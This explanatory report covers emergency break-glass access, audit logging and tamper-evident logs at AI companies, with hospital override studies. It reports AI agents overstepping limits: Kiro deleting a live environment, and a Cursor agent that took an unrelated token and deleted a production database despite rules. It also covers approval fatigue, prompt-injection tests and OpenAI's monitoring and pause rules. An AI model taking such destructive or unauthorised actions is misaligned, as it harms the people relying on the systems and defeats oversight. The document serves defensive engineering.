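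Drills helped Facebook with only part of its recovery from the 2021 outage. The company regularly practised for "storms" by taking a whole service, data centre or region offline. Once engineers had repaired the network, that experience helped them bring services back gradually, without a surge in traffic or electricity use that could have caused new failures. But they had never practised losing the whole network between data centres, and the slow part of the recovery was gaining access to repair it.

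A company can't rehearse a fault it hasn't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, for example by letting trainers choose a rare fault and not telling the trainees what it is. At the invented company, a trainer could break something in staging and tell the team only that answers have become slow. Practice matters for the repair as well as the login. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load. It didn't fix the problem and set off a chain of further failures.

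### Whether emergency access should exist at all

Apple rules out emergency logins to its Private Cloud Compute servers because it could do little to limit what administrators did once logged in. It also says that ransomware gangs routinely try to steal administrators' credentials for this kind of access. Google's engineers argue that a company needs emergency access for when its normal access fails completely, because otherwise it couldn't repair the access system.

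The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they cover different systems. Apple's rule covers servers that handle personal data and keep none of it afterwards, so Apple can wipe or replace a faulty one without losing anything users need. Google's argument covers the control plane, the systems that grant access and manage everything else, which a company can't simply discard. Apple's load balancers can't decrypt requests, so emergency access to them wouldn't break the privacy promise. A company could therefore ban logins on its model servers and still keep a break-glass route into the control plane.

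Barrett and colleagues partly answer Apple's objection. If no tool can reverse a bad change in the way needed, an administrator can still send each command through a proxy for a colleague to approve. Throughout the session, the proxy can connect only to the relevant machines, and the administrator's computer may have no internet access. But approval slows each step, and the proxy may also be down, so some faults will still need more direct access.

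The value of an emergency route also depends on how much harm someone could do by misusing it. Suppose a route shortens one outage by three hours every two years, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone misuses it. It saves an average of 1.5 hours of downtime a year, so it is worth having if one misuse does less harm than 150 hours of downtime. After its outage, Facebook judged that tighter everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. It gave no figures, and the answer may differ between companies or between systems within a company.

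### User data, weights, prompts and shutting a model down

For user data and model weights, the harm is usually permanent, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. Engineers can also repair most outages without reading either. Barrett and colleagues say that a company should always prevent anyone from accessing user data alone, and they make no exception for emergencies. If a fault appears only in real conversations, the invented company could ask affected users for permission to examine theirs, or accept a slower diagnosis.

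Engineers may urgently need to change which model runs, but they don't need to copy the weights to do so. The break-glass tool can let them load any earlier release that the company still approves, by its hash, without letting them download it. This fits the advice in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) to give access to weights only to people who need it and only for as long as they need it. A failure of the key service is harder to handle, because any server that restarts during the outage can't decrypt its weights. Giving an engineer the key would defeat the purpose of encryption. A second key service in another location, with the same attestation rules but separate login and network systems, would keep the protection in place.

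System prompts are easier to restore, but a bad one can reach every user within minutes. OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's prompt in April 2025 shows why a company may want to change a prompt quickly, and the edit to Grok's prompt at 3:15 in the morning two weeks later shows the danger of making such changes easy. The invented company could let one on-call engineer restore a previously approved prompt after a quick test with the current model, but require a second person for any new wording. The same rule would suit the safety filter, so one person could restore an approved threshold but setting a new one would take two.

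The shutdown route should be the most accessible of the four. A false alarm or a malicious shutdown causes an outage, which is expensive but recoverable, while a model giving out dangerous instructions may do lasting harm every minute it stays up. Each of several people should therefore be able to stop the model alone, but restarting it should require the normal approvals. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and wherever a failure develops too fast for people to respond. An assistant that millions of people rely on is expensive to stop, so the company might automate shutdown only for clear signals, such as servers running weights with the wrong hash, and leave other shutdown decisions to the engineer on call.

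The shutdown route must also work when the control plane doesn't. In December 2024 OpenAI's engineers couldn't delete a monitoring service from clusters whose control planes were overloaded, and a company that can stop its model only through a control plane could be unable to stop it in a similar failure. The invented company could add a separate switch that makes its gateway, which receives all user requests, reject them. That would stop answers to users within seconds, but it wouldn't stop programs already running on the servers, so the company also needs a way to cut the servers' network connections or power.

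## Auditing break-glass use

After an emergency, the company has to find out what people did with their access. This is hard if they had a command line, because the log may show only that an engineer opened a session on the control plane at 3:22 and closed it at 3:51. In those 29 minutes the engineer could have replaced an expired certificate, copied a password or raised the filter threshold.

Even a recording of the whole session can be hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues point out that reviewers have to replay the output of programs that redraw the screen before they can read it, and that the recording mixes together sessions that share one connection. The text of a command may also reveal very little. If the engineer ran a script called `fix.sh`, a reviewer needs to know what that file contained at the time.

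### What a useful record holds

Reviewers can do much more with a log of separate actions. When the invented company's login certificate expired, the tool that replaced it could have written an entry like this:

```
who:    m.okafor, code from registered device; approved by j.lind
when:   14 November, 03:31:07 UTC
what:   replace certificate, new certificate hash 8b1e...
where:  login service, main and standby
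why:    INC-2304
```

The hash identifies the exact certificate, so a reviewer can check that the login service now uses it. If an engineer has to run a script, the tool can save a copy of the script and log its hash. Secrets and users' conversations should stay out of the log itself, since many people will read it.

Software can look up INC-2304 and check that the incident was open at 3:31, that it concerned the login service and that this engineer was on duty. It can't run those checks on a free-text reason such as "fixing login, urgent". According to Barrett and colleagues, Google applies the same idea to support staff, who can attach a case number when they open a customer's payment details. Software then checks that the details belong to the customer who opened the case.

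A menu of ready-made reasons is a poor substitute, because the selected reason doesn't point to any other record. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national audit office (Riksrevisjonen), describes tests at four hospital trusts in 2014. Staff had to give a reason before opening certain patient records. They said the ready-made reasons didn't fit their work, and the systems at all four trusts accepted any word or single character instead.

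An incident number can also be misleading if the engineer opened the incident a minute before using break-glass access. The software should flag any incident that only one person reported and no automatic alert supports.

The "who" line reliably identifies the user only if one person uses each login. In two of the four Norwegian trusts, staff had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. A sealed emergency account is shared by design, so the company also needs a record of who took the key out of the safe.

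### Tamper-evident logs

Someone who misuses emergency access has a good reason to edit the log afterwards, and an ordinary log file gives no sign of the edit. A tamper-evident log does, because it ties all its entries to a single hash. For a log with eight entries, the software works as follows:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. It repeats this to get two and then one, the root.
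3. It signs the root together with the time and the number of entries, and sends the result to people outside the team that runs the log.

If anyone changes entry 3, every hash above it changes too, up to the root.

Suppose an auditor has the signed root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The log supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three in order, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million is slightly less than 2^20, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't have to see the other 999,999 entries, some of which may be confidential.

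A second proof shows that nobody has removed or altered earlier entries. Suppose the auditor saved the signed root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old root is the hash covering entries 1 to 4, which is half of the new tree. The log supplies the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and the auditor combines the two hashes and should get the new root. If someone had deleted or altered one of the first four entries, the result would not match. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes, but never more than 21 for a million entries.

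The log can reveal tampering only if someone other than its administrator keeps the old roots. An administrator who controls both the log and its signing key can remove an entry, rebuild the whole tree and sign a new root. They could also show one version of the log to the auditors and another to the engineers, so people who hold roots should compare them. If the company sends the root to an outside party every hour, an insider has at most an hour to alter an entry unnoticed. Apple's public log of its server software relies on the same kind of outside checking.

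Such a log can show that an entry was deleted but can't restore it, so the company needs copies. It also can't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. Its biggest gap is unrecorded actions, which are most likely in an emergency, when the logging system may also be down. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google's proxies have a break-glass mode for such cases in which they can store audit logs locally. Until those entries reach the central log, anyone with full rights on the machine may be able to edit them.

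The company can narrow the gap by comparing the log with evidence from other systems. If the drift check finds that the filter threshold rose to 0.99 at 3:40 and the log has no entry for it, security staff should assume misuse until someone explains it. Reading a file causes no drift, so staff would need network records to catch someone copying the weights. A 600-gigabyte transfer is fairly hard to hide in those records unless the thief sends it slowly.

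### Who reviews a use, and when

The first check should take minutes. *The Data Enclave Advantage* recommends treating break-glass alerts as high priority. When one arrives, someone on the security team can phone the engineer it names, using a number from the company's own records and a phone network that doesn't depend on the broken system. If the engineer didn't use the break-glass access, someone has probably stolen the account.

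Teammates can review the details within a few days. At its weekly meeting, a Google team might discuss the break-glass uses from the previous week's on-call shift. Barrett and colleagues argue that teammates can spot even well-disguised misuse, because they know which systems a person's work requires. They will notice if someone keeps using emergency access to open something unusual. Having to explain each use to the team also discourages people from breaking the glass just because it's quicker.

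But a team can easily miss an attack that moves between teams. Suppose a thief uses one emergency role in each of five teams in the same week, citing a plausible incident number each time. Each team sees a single use and accepts it, but a central security group can see that all five came from the same computer. Google therefore tends to centralise the search for break-ins. The central group can also add tripwires, extra log events that few people know about.

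The reviewer has to understand the action and be free to object to it. Barrett and colleagues note that an internal reviewer may be a friend of the person under review and that an outside auditor may want to be hired again. A subordinate is a worse choice than either because they could lose their job for objecting. The invented company should have a manager's break-glass use reviewed by someone outside that manager's reporting line.

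Reviewers can also approve break-glass uses without properly checking them. To test for this, the company could stage a harmless but clearly improper use every few months and see whether anyone questions it.

### When the person under review runs the logs

An administrator of the logging system can stop the recording, use an emergency role and then restart the recording. An executive without those rights can order an administrator to do the same. Ordinary review won't catch either person if that person also decides what the reviewers see.

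The invented company can make this much harder by keeping the logs in a separate account whose administrators have no access to production. The storage can refuse all deletions for a fixed period, such as a year, even from its own administrators. The outside party that receives the hourly root can raise an alarm when one fails to arrive, so it would also notice if someone stopped the log. Alerts about an executive's emergency access should go to at least two people, one of whom doesn't report to that executive. The board's audit committee or an outside auditor could do the review.

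A company could publish the root hashes of its log of prompt changes. The hashes reveal nothing about the prompts, but publishing them would commit the company to one version of the log, which a court or regulator could check later. Outsiders had no such record for checking xAI's account of the May 2025 Grok incident.

### Restoring the system afterwards

When the outage ends and ordinary logins work again, the company still has to remove any remaining emergency access. The engineer's role expires after an hour, but a session may stay open longer, so the company should close every session. It should then replace any password or key that the engineer used or could have seen, including the PIN of a sealed account. Emergency access can also reach more people than intended. Riksrevisjonen found that one employee's override at the University Hospital of North Norway made a patient's record available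 to other staff for 24 hours.

Engineers then add the repair to the reviewed files so that the next deployment doesn't undo it. If they paused the reconciliation loop, they also have to turn it back on. A pause that expires automatically is safer than one that somebody has to remember to end.

The company also rebuilds every server the engineer touched, saving the evidence first if it suspects misuse. An interactive session makes those servers harder to identify. The log might list four servers when the role gave access to all 400. If a trusted engineer was responding to a clear incident, rebuilding the four is probably enough. If an attacker may have used the role, the company should rebuild all 400, even though that takes hours.

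Finally, the company should ask why the task needed emergency access. Barrett and colleagues say that needing it for a specific task is often a sign that the task needs a safer method. Here, engineers could build a tool that replaces the login service's certificate and does nothing else. It would have to accept the emergency login, because the ordinary one stops working when the certificate expires. An alert 30 days before the expiry date would take even less work.

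### Overuse in hospitals

Researchers have studied emergency override longest in hospitals. In the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad explains that care is hard to predict and that access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis. Hystad writes in a Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), that most safety-critical systems refuse access in cases of doubt, but hospitals allow it.

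Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a hospital record system. Staff overrode the rules so often and in so many parts of the hospital that the overrides were no longer exceptions. The log was too big and the recorded reasons too uninformative to audit for misuse. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, appears to describe the same study and reports that staff used the override to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and that about 45% of users had used it.

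Hystad gathered rates from other Norwegian studies and added new counts from the Sørlandet hospital trust, which had about 6,600 users. The record systems offered a general override for any legitimate need the rules didn't foresee and a separate one for emergencies.

| Hospitals | Period | General override | Emergency override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in central Norway | One month | 54,096 uses, 17% of record views | 67 uses |
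| Rikshospitalet in Oslo | Not stated | About 15% of opened documents | Not stated |
| Sørlandet trust | August and September 2013 | 33,397 uses | 180 uses |

The central Norway figures come from Rostad's research and may describe the 2006 log. Hystad reports that the 67 emergency uses were 0.07% of record views, but if 54,096 uses were 17% of the total, 67 would be about 0.02%.

Most of the Sørlandet overrides were for ordinary work. Four reasons accounted for 77% of them: internal quality checks, questions from a patient's clinician, follow-up work, and requests for documents from authorities, lawyers and insurers. Secretaries averaged about 20 uses each in the two months and senior doctors fewer than eight. People were using the exception because normal access didn't fit their jobs. Giving people a long list of reasons to choose from didn't make their answers honest. At Rikshospitalet,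 a third of the heaviest users didn't deliberately choose a reason.

Volumes like these overwhelm reviewers. Sørlandet had about 550 overrides a day, and checking them all at three minutes each would take more than 27 hours of work a day. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated the problem, concluded that a complete audit was not feasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. Riksrevisjonen found that none of the four trusts it examined checked logs systematically on its own initiative, and thought it would be almost a matter of chance whether they discovered snooping. Australia's privacy regulator, OAIC, found similar neglect of emergency access to a national health record system. Its *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that 65% of survey respondents apparently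 didn't know that their own organisation had used it in 2022.

Software can reduce reviewers' workload. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes work from 2011 by Fabbri and LeFevre, whose program could explain more than 94% of the accesses in hospital logs. But Rikshospitalet, a large hospital, recorded over a million record look-ups in October 2010. If 6% of a million had no explanation, reviewers would still have 60,000 to examine.

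A pilot at hospitals in Oslo used software to look for suspicious patterns in look-ups. According to Hystad, it scored about 7.3 million look-ups, gave 150 an especially high score and passed 29 on to managers. In two surveys, between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff said they had read confidential information without a professional reason, so the software may have missed many such cases. The comparison is rough, though, because staff may have been describing their whole careers, and the pilot tested only eight of the 17 patterns its designers had drawn up.

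Companies should also take seriously the risk that logging deters people from access they need. In one of the surveys Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had kept them from reading such information. An engineer who expects to be interrogated about using break-glass access may likewise hesitate to use it during an outage. Reviewers should treat each use as normal unless they find something wrong with it.

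Break-glass access seems to work better when it guards a small amount of very sensitive material. *From Legislation to Practice* describes a hospital that added a break-the-glass step to genetic reports, and the hospital's logs showed that the step kept more unauthorised people out. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises health systems to drop the step for employees' own patient records in general, but keep it for employees who ask for it. An AI company might reserve break-glass for the control plane, the weights and the safety filter, and give people ordinary temporary access to the rest.

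Hospital override rates are a poor guide to how often engineers will use break-glass access. Thousands of hospital staff can use the override, a wrongly refused request may harm a patient, and most misuse consists of reading records. A company can limit emergency access to a handful of people, and their changes to production usually leave traces outside the log. The cause of the overuse in hospitals is more likely to apply to engineers too. If the pipeline takes a day to deliver a change that people need within the hour, they will declare an emergency to get it through.

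### Measuring overuse

Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often people use emergency procedures for non-emergencies, along with the number of people in production groups and the number of requests that safety checks deny. The invented company could follow a few more figures:

| Measure | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|
| Uses per month | The ordinary tools are missing something or are too slow |
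| Share of uses outside a declared incident | People break the glass for convenience |
| Share of uses for a task that has come up before | Nobody built the safe tool |
| Time from use to completed review | There are too many uses or too few reviewers |
| Uses still open after a week | Old credentials or edited servers remain in service |
| Production changes with no matching log entry | Logging has failed, or someone has avoided it |

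Suppose the company has two real emergencies a year, with one break-glass use each, but its log shows 36 uses. The other 34 point to tools the company should build. With an average of three uses a month, a month with six or more will occur about once a year by chance, so the company should compare quarters or whole years instead of months. It should also count drills separately so that a team that practises often doesn't look careless.

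Managers shouldn't set a target for the number of uses, because engineers under pressure to keep it low may share one session or put off a repair that needs emergency access. The last measure in the table would expose some of that, since it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a use. The company should also report the age of the oldest unreviewed case, because a median review time of two days can hide a use that nobody has looked at for three months.

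## AI agents with access to production

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a command line. Companies now use agents to write configuration, fix faults and respond to alerts. An agent often runs with all the permissions of the engineer who assigned the work, so the audit log records the agent's actions under the engineer's name, even if the engineer never saw them.

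Agents can also undo the benefit of removing people's access. Suppose the invented company had left its original 140 engineers with full rights, and each ran three agents under their own login. Then 560 people and programs could stop all 400 servers. If each had the same 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would rise from 13% to 43% under the first section's formula. Nobody knows the right figure for agents. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since agents built on the same model may misread an outdated document in the same way.

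### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but these engineers could go ahead without it.

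Amazon published a rebuttal the same day as the wider coverage, blaming "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, which The Decoder places in mainland China. No customer contacted Amazon about it. AWS told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

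The two accounts partly agree. Amazon's statement doesn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also described a permissions problem. Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have done the same damage by hand. Its claim of "coincidence" is harder to accept, because an overly broad role may do no harm for years if its holder never uses the extra powers, but an agent that tries whatever might complete its task is more likely to use them. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

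Amazon and the newspaper disagree more sharply about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and said elsewhere that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both sides could be right if the incident affected an internal system. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

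AWS then made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that this control had been missing. The Stack noted that AWS hadn't specified who counts as a peer. This matters because when an engineer approves a change made by their own agent, no second person has reviewed it. The invented company should treat whoever gave the agent its task as the author of the change, and require approval from somebody else.

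An agent can contribute to an outage without having any permissions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. Amazon said only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Internal documents obtained by CNBC described plans for "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

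### Two deleted databases

The people affected have described two other cases in much more detail. Alexey Grigorev lost the database of an online course platform on 26 February 2026, as he recounts under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code and Terraform to set up a new website. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform configuration as the course platform, although Claude Code had advised keeping them separate.

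Grigorev had just changed computers, and the state file was still on his old computer. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building a second copy. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the old one. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes all the infrastructure listed in the state file. Grigorev let it run because he thought the file listed only the duplicates, but it listed the whole course platform.

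The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. AWS support staff found one copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored the data about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. Such mistakes are common, so a person should have read the list of deletions before the command ran.

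The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described it in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging when a login failed. It searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the same volume.

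Crane first had to restore a three-month-old copy, so customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings were missing. Leib (2026) confirms in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab replied that some were limited to one project or environment. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume, though Abdelwahab conceded that the set-up steps didn't make the choice obvious.

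Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That answer is weak evidence of why it acted, since the model wrote it after the event. But Crane's conclusion holds whatever the reason was. An agent can disregard instructions in a prompt, so access tokens and interfaces have to enforce the limits.

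These cases don't show how often agents delete live data. They became public because two owners chose to write about them. Both companies were also small and had fewer controls than a large AI developer should have.

### What an agent's identity should allow

In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe Google's rules for agents, which begin with identity. SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping services running. Agents must not use their developers' standing credentials. Each agent needs its own identity, which systems can distinguish from any person's, and it gets access only when a task requires it. The logs can then show which agent acted, and systems can reserve some actions for people.

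The invented company might give its operations agent these permissions:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read metrics, configuration and error reports | Allowed |
| Read passwords, weights or users' conversations | Blocked |
| Propose an edit to the reviewed files | Allowed |
| Approve an edit, including another agent's | Blocked |
| Restart a slow group of servers | Allowed through the restart tool, within its limits |
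| Delete anything in production | Blocked, though it may propose a deletion |
| Use break-glass access | Blocked |

The second row matters because read-only access can turn into write access. The PocketOS agent gained the ability to delete by reading a file. An agent on an engineer's laptop can usually read everything the engineer can, including saved keys, so a separate identity gives little protection unless the agent also runs in a separate environment without those keys.

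Break-glass access removes the checks that would contain an agent's mistake, at a time when colleagues are busy and monitoring may be down. The invented company's emergency login already needs a one-time code from a registered device. That keeps agents out as long as they can't read the code or take over a session a person has opened. During an outage, an agent can still diagnose the fault and draft commands for an engineer to check and run.

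### Exact plans, slow deletions and separate backups

When an agent proposes a deletion, the pipeline can save the exact plan and apply it only after a person approves it. The agent never runs the command, so it can't swap in a different state file between the approval and the deletion. Google requires every system that agents use to offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out.

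Approvers will sometimes miss things, so deletions should also be reversible. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway let users restore volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both, and to backups. The agent must not be able to waive the delay. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS, but he points out that both can still be turned off from the command line. The permission to turn them off should therefore belong to an identity other than the agent's.

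Backups need their own account and credentials, because in both cases one command removed the data and the ordinary backups together. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, software also restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it to check that the backup works. The same rule covers the invented company's approved weights, old software images and past system prompts, since a rollback depends on all of them.

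### Approval fatigue

Agents can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's requests to take a single action. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

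Requiring human approval in addition to the automated check would have blocked only six more commands, bringing the total to 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. However, the testers were working in an artificial environment and may have been less careful than engineers with their own production systems at stake. Anthropic also sells the tool and was using the results to justify making the automated check the default.

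Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't work, but points out that the check misses 11% of dangerous commands. If the invented company's agents tried one dangerous command a day, the check would miss about 40 a year. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An operations agent is exposed because outsiders can influence the error reports it reads, for example by sending a request that contains instructions. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automated check on. The attempts repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, a small sample of what attackers might try, so agents still need narrow permissions.

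People seem to pay more attention when they see a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its single actions. Some of those rejections are surely about taste or features rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. The invented company could let its agent read and test freely in staging, then ask once for approval of the complete change. It could also cap the number of proposals waiting for each reviewer, so the agent has to stop when reviewers fall behind.

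### AI review of every change

Reviewers face the same problem with code. As AI tools spread at Cloudflare, the number of merge requests (proposed changes to its code) rose from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700. The company now has AI models review them first. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how this works:

1. Software sorts each change by size and by whether it touches security-related files.
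2. Small changes get one general reviewer. Large or sensitive ones get up to seven, each with its own subject, such as security, performance or the company's engineering rules.
3. A coordinating model removes duplicates, checks doubtful findings against the source code and posts one comment.
4. It approves changes with minor problems and blocks those with a critical one.

In 30 days the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests, many of them more than once. The median review took under four minutes, and reviews cost $1.19 on average, or about $156,000 for the month. A human reviewer can override a block by commenting "break glass", and engineers did so on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. This override skips only the AI's verdict, so it is much weaker than emergency access to production. It works as a human control only if an agent can't post the comment from an engineer's account.

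The low override rate shows that the system rarely obstructs work. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because the system leans towards approval and Cloudflare didn't publish how many real faults it misses. The company says the reviewers struggle to judge a change's effect on other systems and to find faults that depend on exact timing, and it doesn't regard them as a replacement for human review. A change that seems to break Cloudflare's engineering rules gets an extra manual review.

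One of those rules bans the programming shortcut that crashed servers in November 2025, except in tests and build scripts. Cloudflare claims that such rules would have prevented both of its 2025 global outages by getting the merge requests behind them rejected. That is plausible for the shortcut, which is easy to spot. But Cloudflare wrote the rule after the outage, and a reviewer is less likely to catch a fault that no rule covers yet.

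An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Google therefore isolates the agent that writes code from those that write the tests or review the result. Using models from different developers might help further, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

### Agents that respond to incidents

Google also has agents that respond to alerts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade them by how much they may do without a person:

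| Level | Who investigates | Who approves a repair | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People |
| 1 | Software | People | People |
| 2 | Software | People | Software |
| 3 | Software | Software, for specific, well-understood faults | Software |
| 4 | Software | Software, including for unfamiliar faults | Software, which tries something else if a repair fails |

Google's AI Operator investigates the cause of an alert and selects a repair. It works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. An agent moves up a level only after its repairs have matched those of human experts often enough on past incidents. The match must be exact, so "roll back" counts only if the agent names the right program and version.

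AI Operator can't carry out a repair directly. It sends a request to a separate control system, which does a dry run, confirms that the repair concerns an open incident and checks for conflicts with other work in progress. If the risk looks unusually high, the system lowers the request from level 3 to level 2 and asks a person. Staff also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once. The control system is close to the central safety check in Zero Touch Production, and it applies the same limits to people and agents.

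The evidence is strongest for agents that only give advice. In a controlled comparison, showing engineers an AI-written guess at the cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. Automatically assembled dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Google's AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Google doesn't report its success rate or how many of its repairs made things worse.

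Papapanagiotou and colleagues also argue that trying to preserve people's manual repair skills is counterproductive, and that engineers should design safety limits instead. This is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's argument and with Google's own advice on mandatory drills. When AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, it hands the incident to a person, so people get the hardest cases with the least practice. An outage may also disable the agent, for instance if it depends on the network or control plane that has failed. The invented company's drills should therefore include having engineers repair a fault with every agent switched off.

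### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter monitoring of models in training and testing. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

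The rule specifies in advance what a team should do about an ambiguous alert. Without it, the team would have an incentive to let an expensive training run continue while it investigates. OpenAI doesn't describe an automatic stop, so the pause still depends on people following the rule. For models at or above the level of one called Sol, the monitoring covers training by reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For the more capable Astra, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

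The invented company could adopt the rule for its operations agent, but have the restart tool finish or reverse the current step before the pause takes effect. A research run can usually stop at any point, but an agent that stops halfway through a repair may leave servers drained and out of use. The restart tool could do this because it already has to handle a crash between steps.

Thirty minutes is also far too slow for some kinds of harm. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, and no team could have answered a page in that time. A pause rule can limit harm that builds up over hours, such as an agent slowly copying data or gaining access to other systems. But the company has to guard against a single destructive command by withholding the permissions needed to run it and keeping backups where the agent can't reach them.

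## What security standards require and what AI developers report

Most of the rules described so far, including OpenAI's 30-minute rule, were written by the companies that follow them. Governments and outside experts have begun to write rules too, mostly to prevent the theft of model weights. Few of these rules address unauthorized changes to a model, its prompt or its safety filter in any detail.

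### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five widely used security levels. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. For each level, the report names the attackers a system should be able to stop and lists the measures this probably takes. To reach a level, a company must first meet all the lower ones.

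| Level | Attackers | Where the weights are | Who can reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly with ordinary cloud providers, encrypted | Relevant groups of employees |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Only on servers, never on laptops | Relevant employees with hardware security keys, which can mean a whole development team |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few centrally managed locations | Limited numbers of people, through restricted interfaces |
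| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Separate machines with a hardware limit on output | As SL3, with a 24-hour wait for changes to the interface code |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware | Nobody alone |

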